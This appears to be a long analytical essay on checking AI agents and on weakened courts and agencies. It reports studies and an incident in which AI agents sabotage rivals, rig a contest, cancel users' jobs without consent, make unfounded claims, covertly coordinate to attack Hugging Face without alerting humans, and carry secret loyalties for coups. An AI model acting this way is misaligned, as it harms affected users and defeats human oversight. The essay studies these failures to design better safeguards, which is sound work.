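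This result doesn't refute Drexler, because the market had most of the features that he expects to help collusion. Its few sellers were similar and made repeated decisions in public view. But many real markets have those features too, and the result shows that blocking private messages isn't enough to prevent collusion.

AI systems with identical training don't necessarily share interests, since different instructions can make them rivals. In Anthropic's experiment with incompatible instructions, which Brin cited, the three agents that attacked one another were copies of one model, each told to translate the same program into a different programming language. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for up to four hours at a time.

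But the agents didn't always remain rivals. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or didn't end at all. But 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then relented. In many of the truces, agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in.

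In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed among themselves to test which language produced the fastest program, and the losers gave up their instructions and let the winner take over. The contest wasn't entirely fair, because the agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

A truce is good for stopping the sabotage but less reassuring for a plan that relies on rivalry, because agents that can settle a dispute by dropping their instructions might also drop an instruction to expose one another.

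### Agents that act for different people

AI agents can have separate interests without being in open conflict. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents whose users had different goals but had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Across 77 scenarios and up to five models, they compared teams of separate agents, one for each user, with a single coordinator that served everyone. The teams did worse in all four settings. With a shared computing budget, for example, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for the coordinator.

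In the setting with the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In another setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, 58 per cent of runs with Opus 5 teams included at least one unfounded claim about a person. An AI judge identified these claims, and the researchers didn't compare its labels with human ones. Still, the results suggest that separate interests can give agents a reason to take resources or make unfounded claims without making them better at catching others who do.

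Larger teams also had a larger share of bystanders. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of agents in teams of four did anything at all, compared with 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. The informer calculation, however, assumed that each agent's chance of reporting stays the same as the group grows. If agents reported at those two rates and decided independently, increasing the group from four to sixteen would lower the chance of at least one report from 99 per cent to 81 per cent.

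The personal assistants often placed the group's order before reading messages from the others. In reruns of failed Opus 5 runs, 46 per cent of orders respected the request that the team had previously ignored. Letting only a lead agent place the order barely changed that share, but blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73 per cent. This rule resembles a judge's duty to hear both sides, and it worked without making any agent more public-spirited.

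### Reviewers who share a model and a goal

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that share the same interests and the same model. It compared a single agent with teams, each made up of a manager and eight programmers that were all copies of one Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

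The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 but at most 5 with two less capable models. But the gap didn't always grow with ability. When the task was recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

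None of the review arrangements tested consistently brought the teams back to the single agent's level. The researchers tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having programmers review one another and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system.

The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to somebody else. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients or fix it when they did notice. Those three differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in the news task.

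The most reliable remedy was to give the team a written safety specification and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with power to change anyone's work. Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar pattern when teams wrote consulting proposals, some of them for unethical projects. The safety lead ran on the same model as everyone else, so it can't have succeeded by making different errors from the other agents. The ordinary reviewers apparently failed more because they lacked a reason to act than because they couldn't see the problem.

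This result favours an appointed overseer over mutual checking, at least among well-meaning agents. But a team that relies on one safety lead has nobody to correct that lead. The study also tested only Claude models, and none of the agents was trying to cheat.

### The July 2026 incident

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a larger, unplanned test of all three requirements. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Drexler's argument assumes that designers can limit what systems tell one another, but the designers in this case failed to do so.

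Giving the agents separate tasks didn't give them separate interests. They freely shared what they learned, and some accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks to get information for the group. METR noticed no agents free-riding on the group's work. Anderson reports that OpenAI partly attributes this cooperation to training that prepares agents to work under a coordinating agent, which may have taught them to defer to others.

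The agents were also poor informers. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few had ethical doubts. METR searched their records and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had even a 1 per cent chance of reporting, the chance that none would report would have been about six in a million. Either nearly every agent was far less likely than that to report, or the agents tended to decide alike. We can't tell which from the records, but both are bad for a plan that relies on informers.

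Some agents did restrain others. One considered the attack malicious and refused to join it. Another objected to an agent's suggestion of emailing a stranger to get access to private data, and the agent dropped the idea. But both agents in that exchange continued to treat the group as the proper authority and didn't turn to a human.

Being able to identify one another helped the group cooperate. After a case of mistaken identity, some agents began signing their messages so that others could tell who had sent them. They used the signatures mainly to make their instructions to one another more trustworthy. A register of agents could help conspirators in the same way if it let them identify one another but gave no outsider the power to punish them.

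The investigation was also vulnerable to shared errors. METR had far too many records for people to read, so it relied heavily on AI analysts, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models whose agents had taken part. METR acknowledged that it would have struggled to tell if the model's analysis was misleading. Repeating the main searches with another developer's model would have helped guard against a shared blind spot.

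Some agents didn't report misconduct because they thought it wasn't their job, and others because they saw no easy way to reach a human. An inexpensive response is for developers to make reporting part of every agent's task and provide a channel that the other agents can't read or block. It is still unknown whether a reward would add anything, because no agent in the incident or the three studies was offered one for exposing another's misconduct. Researchers could test Brin's idea by planting a cheating agent in a group, varying the reward and the mix of models, and counting true reports and false accusations.

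## Speed, irreversible harm and who carries out the ruling

Markets, courts and science usually correct mistakes only after they happen. A journal, for example, may retract a paper that other scientists have relied on for years.

Correcting mistakes afterwards can fail in two ways. The correction can come too late to matter, for example if a court rules on a model that its developer replaced two years earlier. The harm can also be irreversible, in which case even an immediate ruling can only establish who was to blame.

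*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which harm becomes permanent before a court can act. A prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. A warden with a grudge forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to stop the medicine. The prisoner tries to get an emergency court order, but the lawyer can't return the call until the next day, when the damage is already permanent. An earlier call could have prevented it. The prisoner can sue the warden and will probably receive money, but a judgment can't restore their sight.

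### How long correction takes

In the year to June 2026, the median federal civil case that reached trial in the United States took 33.7 months to get there, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. In the District of Columbia, the median was 66.4 months. Both medians run from the original filing to the day the trial begins, according to U.S. Courts' *Table T-3*, so they exclude the trial and any appeal.

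Journals are faster but still slow. Björk and Solomon (2013) found in *The Publishing Delay in Scholarly Peer-Reviewed Journals* that the average time from submission to publication ranged from about nine months in chemistry to 18 months in business and economics.

Developers now replace their models much faster than that. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and was soon briefing officials on its successor, Astra. By early December, Gray Swan had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which means OpenAI had developed at least two newer versions in five months or less.

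| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Federal civil case, from filing to the start of trial | 33.7 months (median) |
| Journal article, from submission to publication | 9 to 18 months (averages by field) |
| OpenAI's new model versions, July to December 2026 | One every 2.5 months or less |
| OpenAI's agent incident, from the first signs to understanding them | About 2 months |

At that pace, OpenAI would release about 13 newer versions between the filing of a lawsuit and the first day of trial.

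This comparison makes courts look slower than they usually are, because few cases go to trial. Only 1,462 of the 355,243 federal civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025 went to trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*. The median time for all civil cases in the year to June 2026 was 6.9 months. Anthropic won its San Francisco case without a trial, six months after the Defense Department's ultimatum. A late ruling can also be useful if it is about a practice rather than a particular model. An order to isolate test environments properly would still apply to a model's thirteenth version.

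Faster judges wouldn't have shortened the delay in the agent incident, because nobody can bring a dispute to a judge before recognising that it exists. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the gap between technology and institutions will grow. It expects AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, while people go on thinking and meeting at their usual speed. As an illustration, it imagines the last century happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasted only 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision.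 If technology sped up tenfold and courts didn't, a 33.7-month wait for trial would span as much technological change as 28 years do now. The tenfold speed-up is a forecast, but courts would struggle even with a threefold one.

### Stopping harm before it happens

The obvious response is to act before the harm occurs, which means the referee has to rely on a prediction. Each way of acting early requires somebody to know something in advance.

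An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a judge can issue an emergency one within hours. The person asking for it must know what is about to happen and show that it would probably cause harm that money can't repair. The prisoner could have shown this, but a company that an escaped agent will attack next week can't, because it doesn't know it is a target. The order may also fail to control the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an agent whose only reason to obey the law is to keep its owner out of trouble would treat an injunction as one more risk to manage. It would disobey the order if it found a way to do so without exposing its owner to punishment.

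Bills in Congress would require approval before release. Such approval requires a list of dangers, tests that can detect them and a standard for passing. It can also come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so a rule about releases would not have stopped them. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore let an outside supervisor also block very large training runs and confine agents to a closed test environment.

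Delay can also do permanent harm. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recall that after the United States tightened its approval of medicines in 1962, critics complained of a "drug lag" that kept useful treatments from patients. A patient can die waiting for a drug, so a regulator can't avoid irreversible mistakes just by refusing approval, although refusal is easier to justify when release could do far more harm than delay.

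In a staged release, a developer gives the model to a few users first and adds more if nothing goes wrong. This works if the harm shows up early and on a small scale. If a fault causes a disaster once in every million conversations, a first stage of 100,000 conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. The developer would probably see nothing wrong, extend the release to 100 million conversations and cause about 100 disasters. The developer must also be able to withdraw the model. It can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

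Automatic halts remove the need for a decision during a crisis. American stock exchanges, for example, stop trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7 per cent, except near the end of the day. An AI developer could stop a test whenever an agent made an unauthorised connection. In May, such a rule could have stopped OpenAI's agents before anybody understood what they were doing. But somebody has to choose a signal that appears before the harm, set the level that triggers a halt, and keep the monitor out of the agents' reach. If false alarms are common, staff will want to raise the level.

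Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a slower kind of halt, based on two published figures: how long a developer took to build each new generation of its system, and how long an independent team took to finish a review whose contents the team had fixed beforehand. The developer would also state in advance which parts of the review must be complete before it took the next major step. The figures would show whether review was falling behind development, but they wouldn't measure safety, since a long review can be a poor one.

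### The people behind a ruling

These measures all depend on someone to carry them out. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist 78* that courts have "neither force nor will" and rely on the executive to enforce their judgments. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock, despite a federal court's order to desegregate it. The students could attend only after President Eisenhower sent soldiers to protect them.

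People also defend the law by refusing orders. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, but lawmakers met and voted against the decree within hours. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not obeyed. Yoon disputed the testimony.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove this protection without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument about governments runs as follows:

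1. Governments serve people partly because voters can remove them, and partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight.
2. AI becomes better or cheaper at much of this work, and governments that refuse to use it fall behind their rivals.
3. Governments then get more of their money from AI companies' profits and more of their force from machines.
4. Elections and courts continue, but a government loses less by ignoring them.

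Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from workers and half of them go on strike. It loses 40 per cent of its revenue and will probably negotiate. If AI companies' profits later provide 90 per cent of its revenue and workers provide the other 10, the same strike costs it only 5 per cent.

The same change would weaken markets as a check on sellers. Consumers can punish a bad seller because they have money to spend, and most of them earn it by working. If wages shrink, sellers have less reason to care what consumers think.

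Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil income as a partial precedent, because governments that don't need to tax their citizens tend to answer to them less. Norway is a counterexample, a democracy with great oil wealth, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its government still needs Norwegian police, soldiers and officials. Its history suggests that established institutions can survive when a government loses one kind of dependence on its people, but not what would happen if the government stopped needing them altogether.

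*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped after AI had replaced most office workers, governments would still depend on the people who drive the tanks and guard the prisons. The argument behind these scenarios is strongest if AI replaces nearly everyone whose refusal to carry out orders would matter.

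### Seizing power with fewer people

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines deliberate attempts to seize power using AI. It argues that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to try, and that they could succeed even in an established democracy.

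*AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run a government. AI loyal only to a leader could reduce this need. Somebody could also give AI systems a secret loyalty that buyers would struggle to detect, so a government might install them without knowing whom they served. Finally, a few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons or break into computers.

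Suppose an illegal order needs 20 officers, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 12 per cent. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of them, the chance that the order is carried out rises to 59 per cent. Whoever gives the order doesn't have to replace every officer, because each replacement removes a chance of refusal.

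Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share their best systems with several parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent providers. These measures would make a secret plot harder but would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, in which each step may be public, legal and popular.

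No government has yet replaced its soldiers and officials with AI, so both arguments rest on history and reasoning. Human refusal is unreliable, since many soldiers and officials have carried out terrible orders. A well-designed AI system might refuse such orders more often than they did.

### AI systems that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents that way, at least for government and other high-stakes work. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that obeys the law only to protect its owner. Their "law-following AI" would refuse illegal orders even if nobody would find out.

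To show why liability isn't enough, O'Keefe and colleagues replace the prison warden with an AI agent that does the same thing. The American civil rights law that lets the prisoner sue the warden applies only to a "person", which the agent is not. The medical staff did nothing wrong, because the agent deceived them. In states where the government is also immune, the prisoner has nobody to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues would bar an agent from such a job until somebody had demonstrated that it rigorously follows the law. Courts could cancel orders from an unlawful agent, and special chips could block agents that lack a certificate.

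*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an evaluation of the proposal, traces it to the ordinary law on employees and other agents. People who break the law for an employer remain personally answerable, so the employer can't escape the law by delegating. But an AI agent has no savings or freedom to lose, so its design has to keep it from breaking the law, as fear of punishment does for people. The proposal is therefore only as reliable as the tests of that design, and some models behave better when they recognise a test.

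Obeying existing law may also be too low a standard. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts that are harmless when people do them become harmful when AI systems do them at great speed and scale. For instance, many agents together might learn to get around rules written to stop human traders from manipulating markets. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to an AI system.

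Perfect obedience to the law can also be dangerous. Law-following AI officers would have enforced the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which required Americans to help return people who had escaped from slavery, whereas some northern juries refused to convict those who broke it. A leader who controls the legislature could also change the law and then give orders that no law-following system would refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, but leave open how much to allow.

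### What Anthropic asks of Claude

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 covers some of the cases that the law misses. In it, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the passage in which Anthropic says it wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". Like Kulveit and Davidson, Anthropic reasons that AI could replace the people who might have refused.

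The constitution also puts a high priority on not undermining appropriate human oversight, because training may have given Claude bad values that nobody has noticed. Claude may decline to take part in something, but it shouldn't try to stop it by lying, sabotaging the work or resisting retraining. These limits are a sensible precaution against a model that wrongly decides its overseers are illegitimate, but they also mean that whoever controls the training can train Claude not to refuse.

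The constitution doesn't cover every model either. Anthropic wrote it for its generally available Claude models and says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A government could use one of those or go to another company, as Judge Lin said the Defense Department was free to do. Claude's refusal would stop an illegitimate order only if the government could find no other model or person to carry it out.

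### Keeping people and public institutions strong

The simplest way to keep people able to refuse orders is to keep people in the jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of banning AI agents from government, because the public would miss out on better services. A narrower rule could reserve a few powers for people, such as making arrests, holding prisoners and firing weapons, and let AI do the paperwork. Competition with rival states would still put pressure on governments to relax the military part of that rule. The people in those jobs would also need some source of information other than the AI systems they were meant to restrain.

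Courts and legislatures could get capable AI of their own. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends that governments start testing AI decision-making tools now and remove bureaucratic obstacles to using them. If only the executive had such tools, it could produce orders and legal arguments faster than judges and lawmakers could examine them. But a court's AI can only help a judge understand an order, and an executive that controlled the computers could switch it off. If every branch rented the same model, they would all be exposed to its blind spots and any secret loyalty it had.

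Legislatures have one power that doesn't depend on speed: control of the budget. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that legislatures refuse to fund military and intelligence AI unless someone is publicly accountable for who can stop it. This works only while the executive needs the legislature to approve its funding.

Giving citizens shares in AI companies, or computing power of their own, would deal more directly with the loss of wages, because people could keep some influence over the economy without working. But property is also a legal right, and its owners need courts and police to defend it. If the courts and police no longer answered to the public, the government could take the shares back.

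### When branches of government disagree

An AI agent can't refuse illegal orders unless somebody decides which orders are illegal. The president's lawyers might say an order is lawful while a district judge says it isn't. An appeal would take months, but ten thousand AI agents might have to act that night.

If the AI agents follow the president's lawyers, they will carry out anything those lawyers approve. Yet the president has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require agents to disregard the president's interpretation. If the agents use their own judgement, the company that trained them gains influence over constitutional questions, and an unusual reading of the law could take effect across the government at once.

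O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for an agent to predict how a court would rule, leaving out the chance of bribed judges or a presidential pardon. But many disputes inside the executive never reach a court, so the agent may have few rulings to predict from. If agents followed every new ruling immediately, a single district judge could redirect all the government's agents. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. Even then, courts can disagree, as those in San Francisco and Washington did over Anthropic.

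When human officials face the same conflicts, some obey, some refuse and some resign, which slows the government down and gives the courts time to decide. Ten thousand copies of one model would probably all do the same thing. Using models from several suppliers would bring back some variety, though two citizens with identical cases might then receive different treatment.

Agents could also choose whichever action is easier to reverse until the courts have finished, such as freezing a disputed payment instead of sending it, or postponing a deportation. An agent would then only need to recognise that there is a serious legal dispute and that one option does permanent harm, which is easier than settling the dispute. However, opponents could use weak lawsuits to delay a policy, and in an epidemic neither acting nor waiting may be reversible.

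Even a final ruling from the highest court has no effect on AI agents that somebody has retrained to ignore it. A law that requires agents to obey the courts must therefore also specify who may retrain them, and give the courts a way to check this without relying on the executive.

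## Are courts, agencies and other public referees being weakened?

A law that makes AI agents obey the courts helps only if the courts can still do their job. Many people think courts and other public bodies are getting weaker, but "weaker" can mean at least five different things.

| What the referee loses | Example |
|---|---|
| Independence | The government can fire an official for an unwelcome decision |
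| Resources | A court has too few judges to hear its cases |
| Information | An agency stops collecting figures that people rely on |
| Compliance | Officials ignore or evade a court's order |
| Trust | People stop believing that decisions are fair |

These losses don't always happen together. A court can be fully independent while the government ignores its orders, and an agency can have a large budget but do whatever the president wants.

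Trust is especially likely to change without any change in a court's fairness. The polling company Gallup found that the share of Americans with confidence in their courts fell from 59 per cent in 2020 to 35 per cent in 2024, before President Trump's second term began. People can lose trust in a court because it rules against their side. In July 2025, 75 per cent of Republicans but only 11 per cent of Democrats told Gallup they approved of the Supreme Court's work. Low trust is therefore poor evidence that a court has become less fair, although it may make the court's rulings easier to defy.

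### Three international measures

The World Justice Project asks the public and legal experts how the law works in practice. Its 2026 index came out on 21 October. It covers 143 countries and draws on 215,000 households and 3,400 experts, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Recesja praworządności trwa. Polska wyłamuje się z globalnego trendu* (2026), a Polish newspaper report.

V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to rate countries on hundreds of questions. A statistical model turns many of their ratings into scores from 0 to 1. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores for 2025.

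International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm, combines data from many sources into indices that go back to 1975. Its *Global Democracy Report* (2026) summarises the latest results. V-Dem is one of the main sources for these indices, so the two measures share some errors, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The World Justice Project runs its own surveys.

| Measure | World | United States |
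|---|---|---|
| World Justice Project | In 2026, overall scores fell in 62% of countries, and courts' power to limit the government fell in 63% | In 2025, 27th of 143 overall, after a fall caused partly by weaker limits on government power |
| International IDEA | In 2025, judicial independence was at its lowest for 36 years | Nearly half of 30 indicators, including judicial independence, were at their lowest since 1975 |
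| V-Dem | From 2015 to 2025, the rule of law got worse in 22 countries and better in 7 | In 2025, legislative limits on the executive lost a third of their value |

The World Justice Project's figure of 62 per cent seems to show a much wider decline than V-Dem's 22 countries, which are about 12 per cent of the 179 it classifies. The figures differ mainly because the World Justice Project counts every country whose score fell in a year, even slightly. V-Dem counts a country only if its score fell by at least 0.05 over ten years and the change was larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. Many countries seem to be declining slightly, and a smaller number are declining substantially.

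The weakening of courts also differs from the general trend. Overall declines were somewhat less common in 2026 than a year earlier, when the World Justice Project (2025) found them in 68 per cent of countries. But declines in courts' power to limit the government became slightly more common, up from 61 per cent of countries in the 2025 report.

Business Law Today's *Rule of Law Recession Accelerates as Authoritarian Trend Deepens, WJP Index Finds* reports that only five countries had a larger overall fall than the United States in the World Justice Project's 2025 Rule of Law Index, and that the United States got worse on seven of the index's eight factors. V-Dem found that Congress's power to restrain the president was weaker in 2025 than at any time in over a century, while elections remained stable.

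Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) shows that some of the decline began earlier. The US score for political rights and civil liberties has fallen from 93 to 81 out of 100 since 2005. The tracker's first issue, in November, gave its most serious rating to government accountability and freedom of the media, but not to access to justice.

Some countries have improved. Poland's score in the World Justice Project's index has risen by 4.22 per cent since 2023, the largest three-year gain anywhere, and the country now ranks 32nd. The World Justice Project credits the recovery of democratic controls and institutional safeguards. An election in 2023 replaced a government that had tried for years to bring judges under political control. The recovery is incomplete, as Poland still ranks 24th of the 31 countries in its region. V-Dem also records a recovery in Brazil in 2023.

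### The argument that experts have become gloomier

Experts who regularly read that democracy is dying may start to give lower scores for the same behaviour. Suppose experts everywhere became harsher by 0.03 over ten years. A country whose institutions declined by 0.02 would then appear to fall by 0.05, enough to reach V-Dem's threshold. A country that improved by 0.06 would appear to gain only 0.03 and would no longer be listed as improving.

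The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) raised this possibility in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*. They looked at facts that need less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders get around term limits, and attacks on journalists. They found little sign of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. They didn't claim to have proved the experts were biased. Leaders might also have found ways of weakening democracy that such facts don't capture.

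Members of the V-Dem team, led by Carl Henrik Knutsen (2024), replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that this second explanation was more likely. A leader can keep winning real elections while pressuring judges and broadcasters, and a count of election results won't show that pressure. The team also checked whether its experts had become more pessimistic and found little evidence that they had.

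V-Dem's model can correct for an expert who rates more harshly than the others, partly because many experts rate the same hypothetical cases. If all the experts became harsher together, the change would be harder to detect, just as an error is harder to catch when three AI checkers share the same blind spot. The World Justice Project's household surveys help because they ask the public rather than experts, but the public reads the same news and could become harsher at the same time.

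The criticism is strongest against the small changes in many countries that make up the world averages. It does much less to explain why a country would lose a third of its score in one year. A country that started at 0.9 would lose 0.3, ten times the imagined change in mood. General gloom also wouldn't explain why the experts' view of Poland improved. For the United States, readers don't have to rely on scores, because the main changes are on the public record.

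### What Trump v. Slaughter ended

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914. The FTC investigates unfair competition and deceptive business practices, and can hold its own trials, in which the commissioners decide whether a company broke the law. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the FTC has five commissioners who serve staggered seven-year terms, and that no more than three may belong to the same party.

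The original law let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. It refused similar protection to the single directors of two financial agencies in 2020 and 2021, as Ballotpedia recounts.

In March 2025, Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of the grounds for removal listed in the law. Both sued, but Bedoya later resigned. The lower courts sided with Slaughter, according to Mayer Brown (2026). On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

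Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion starts from the words of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to the president. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The FTC enforces the law, so it exercises executive power.
2. Officials who exercise that power do so on the president's behalf.
3. The president can answer for what they do only if he can remove them.

Roberts argues that removal keeps officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). On this view, a commissioner nobody can fire has power over the public without answering to it. Smith's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) defends the ruling and stresses that it gives the same power to any president.

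Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, as they had in September 2025, when the court let Trump keep Slaughter out of office while it considered the case. In the earlier dissent, Kagan wrote that both the law and the court's own precedent forbade the president from firing a commissioner "without any reason" (Good Morning America, 2025).

Justice Kagan made the constitutional argument in a 2020 dissent, writing that the Constitution says nothing about removing officials except by impeachment and gives Congress wide authority to organise the government. Since the country's early years, Congress has used that authority to give certain financial officials some independence from presidents. At the hearing in December 2025, Kagan added the practical argument that Congress let agencies write rules and judge cases on the understanding that the president wouldn't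 control them. If the court removes only that condition, she argued, the president gains powers that Congress never meant to give him.

The majority relies on voters to restrain the agencies, while the dissenters rely on laws that limit the president's control over them. Those laws can protect a lazy or captured agency as well as an honest one. Voters do check a president's general policy, but they choose a president every four years on many questions at once, and few will ever hear that an agency dropped a case against a particular company. The majority's check is therefore weakest in individual disputes, where a referee most needs independence.

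### Which agencies the ruling affects

Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026) says the ruling covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Trump has also fired Democratic members of bodies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products. The ruling's reasoning would presumably also apply to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors.

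Roberts set apart the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled on Trump's attempt to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. Bomboy (2026) describes this ruling as narrow in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The court found that the administration had failed to give Cook a chance to argue her case.

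In an earlier order, the court had described the Federal Reserve as "uniquely structured" and "quasi-private", and compared it to the national banks of the country's first decades, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*. Kagan replied that the Federal Reserve's independence had the same legal foundation as that of the other agencies. Four justices dissented in Cook's case, so the exception for the Federal Reserve has only narrow support on the court. Clarence Thomas called the ruling "an unprecedented incursion on the Executive Branch", the ABA Journal reports.

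*Slaughter* clearly reduces the FTC's independence, but it doesn't reduce the agency's budget or its power to demand documents, and companies can still challenge FTC decisions in court. The ruling may indirectly limit what the public learns about the agency. A commissioner from the minority party can read confidential files and publish a dissent, but the law only limits each party to three of the five seats and doesn't require the president to fill the other two.

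### The labour statistics chief

Markets need facts that buyers and sellers both accept. Employers, investors and central bankers all use the monthly employment figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and payments on some contracts and government bonds rise with its measure of inflation.

On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump called the figures rigged, without offering evidence, and fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The bureau revises its figures every month because many employers reply late. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, said that staff finish the figures before the commissioner sees them.

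The dismissal weakened the bureau's independence, because its next head knows that publishing an unwelcome number can get them fired. But that doesn't mean its numbers are now false. Five weeks later, the bureau reported only 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June to a loss of 13,000, figures that an agency trying to please the president would be unlikely to publish.

Argentina's official inflation figures became unreliable after the government replaced senior staff at the statistics agency in 2007. The economist Alberto Cavallo then collected supermarket prices online and found that inflation averaged about 20 per cent a year, compared with an official figure of about 8 per cent. Outsiders can use the same method to check American inflation figures, but a national survey of employment has no equally simple substitute.

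The bureau's lack of resources has so far done more visible damage to its figures. In 2025 it stopped collecting prices in three cities because it couldn't afford to continue. That autumn's government shutdown prevented its household survey, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for October 2025.

### Who decides on research grants

Peer reviewers advise government agencies on which research to fund. Trump's executive order of 7 August 2025, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, directs each agency to have a senior political appointee review new grants for consistency with the president's priorities. Peer reviewers may still give recommendations, but appointees must not routinely defer to them. The order also directs agencies to write grants that they can cancel when priorities change.

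Reviewers' scores were only advice before the order too. Agency officials could pass over a highly rated project, and elected governments have always chosen which subjects deserve public money. There is a reasonable case for letting governments choose, because scientists can favour their own fields and taxpayers have no other way to object. Under the order, however, a political appointee examines individual projects, which isn't necessary for a general decision such as spending more on cancer research.

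Courts have given researchers only partial protection. In June 2025 William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that the National Institutes of Health had illegally cancelled hundreds of grants. In August the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the part of his order that restored the money, because it thought claims about cancelled grants belonged in a different court. It left in place his ruling against the policy behind the cancellations.

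The order weakens the independence of grant review but doesn't apply to journals, which can still accept or reject any paper. Its effect on science is unknown. Researchers could measure part of it by comparing how often highly rated projects were denied funding before and after August 2025. That comparison would miss scientists who stopped proposing subjects they expected an appointee to reject.

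### Whether the government obeys court orders

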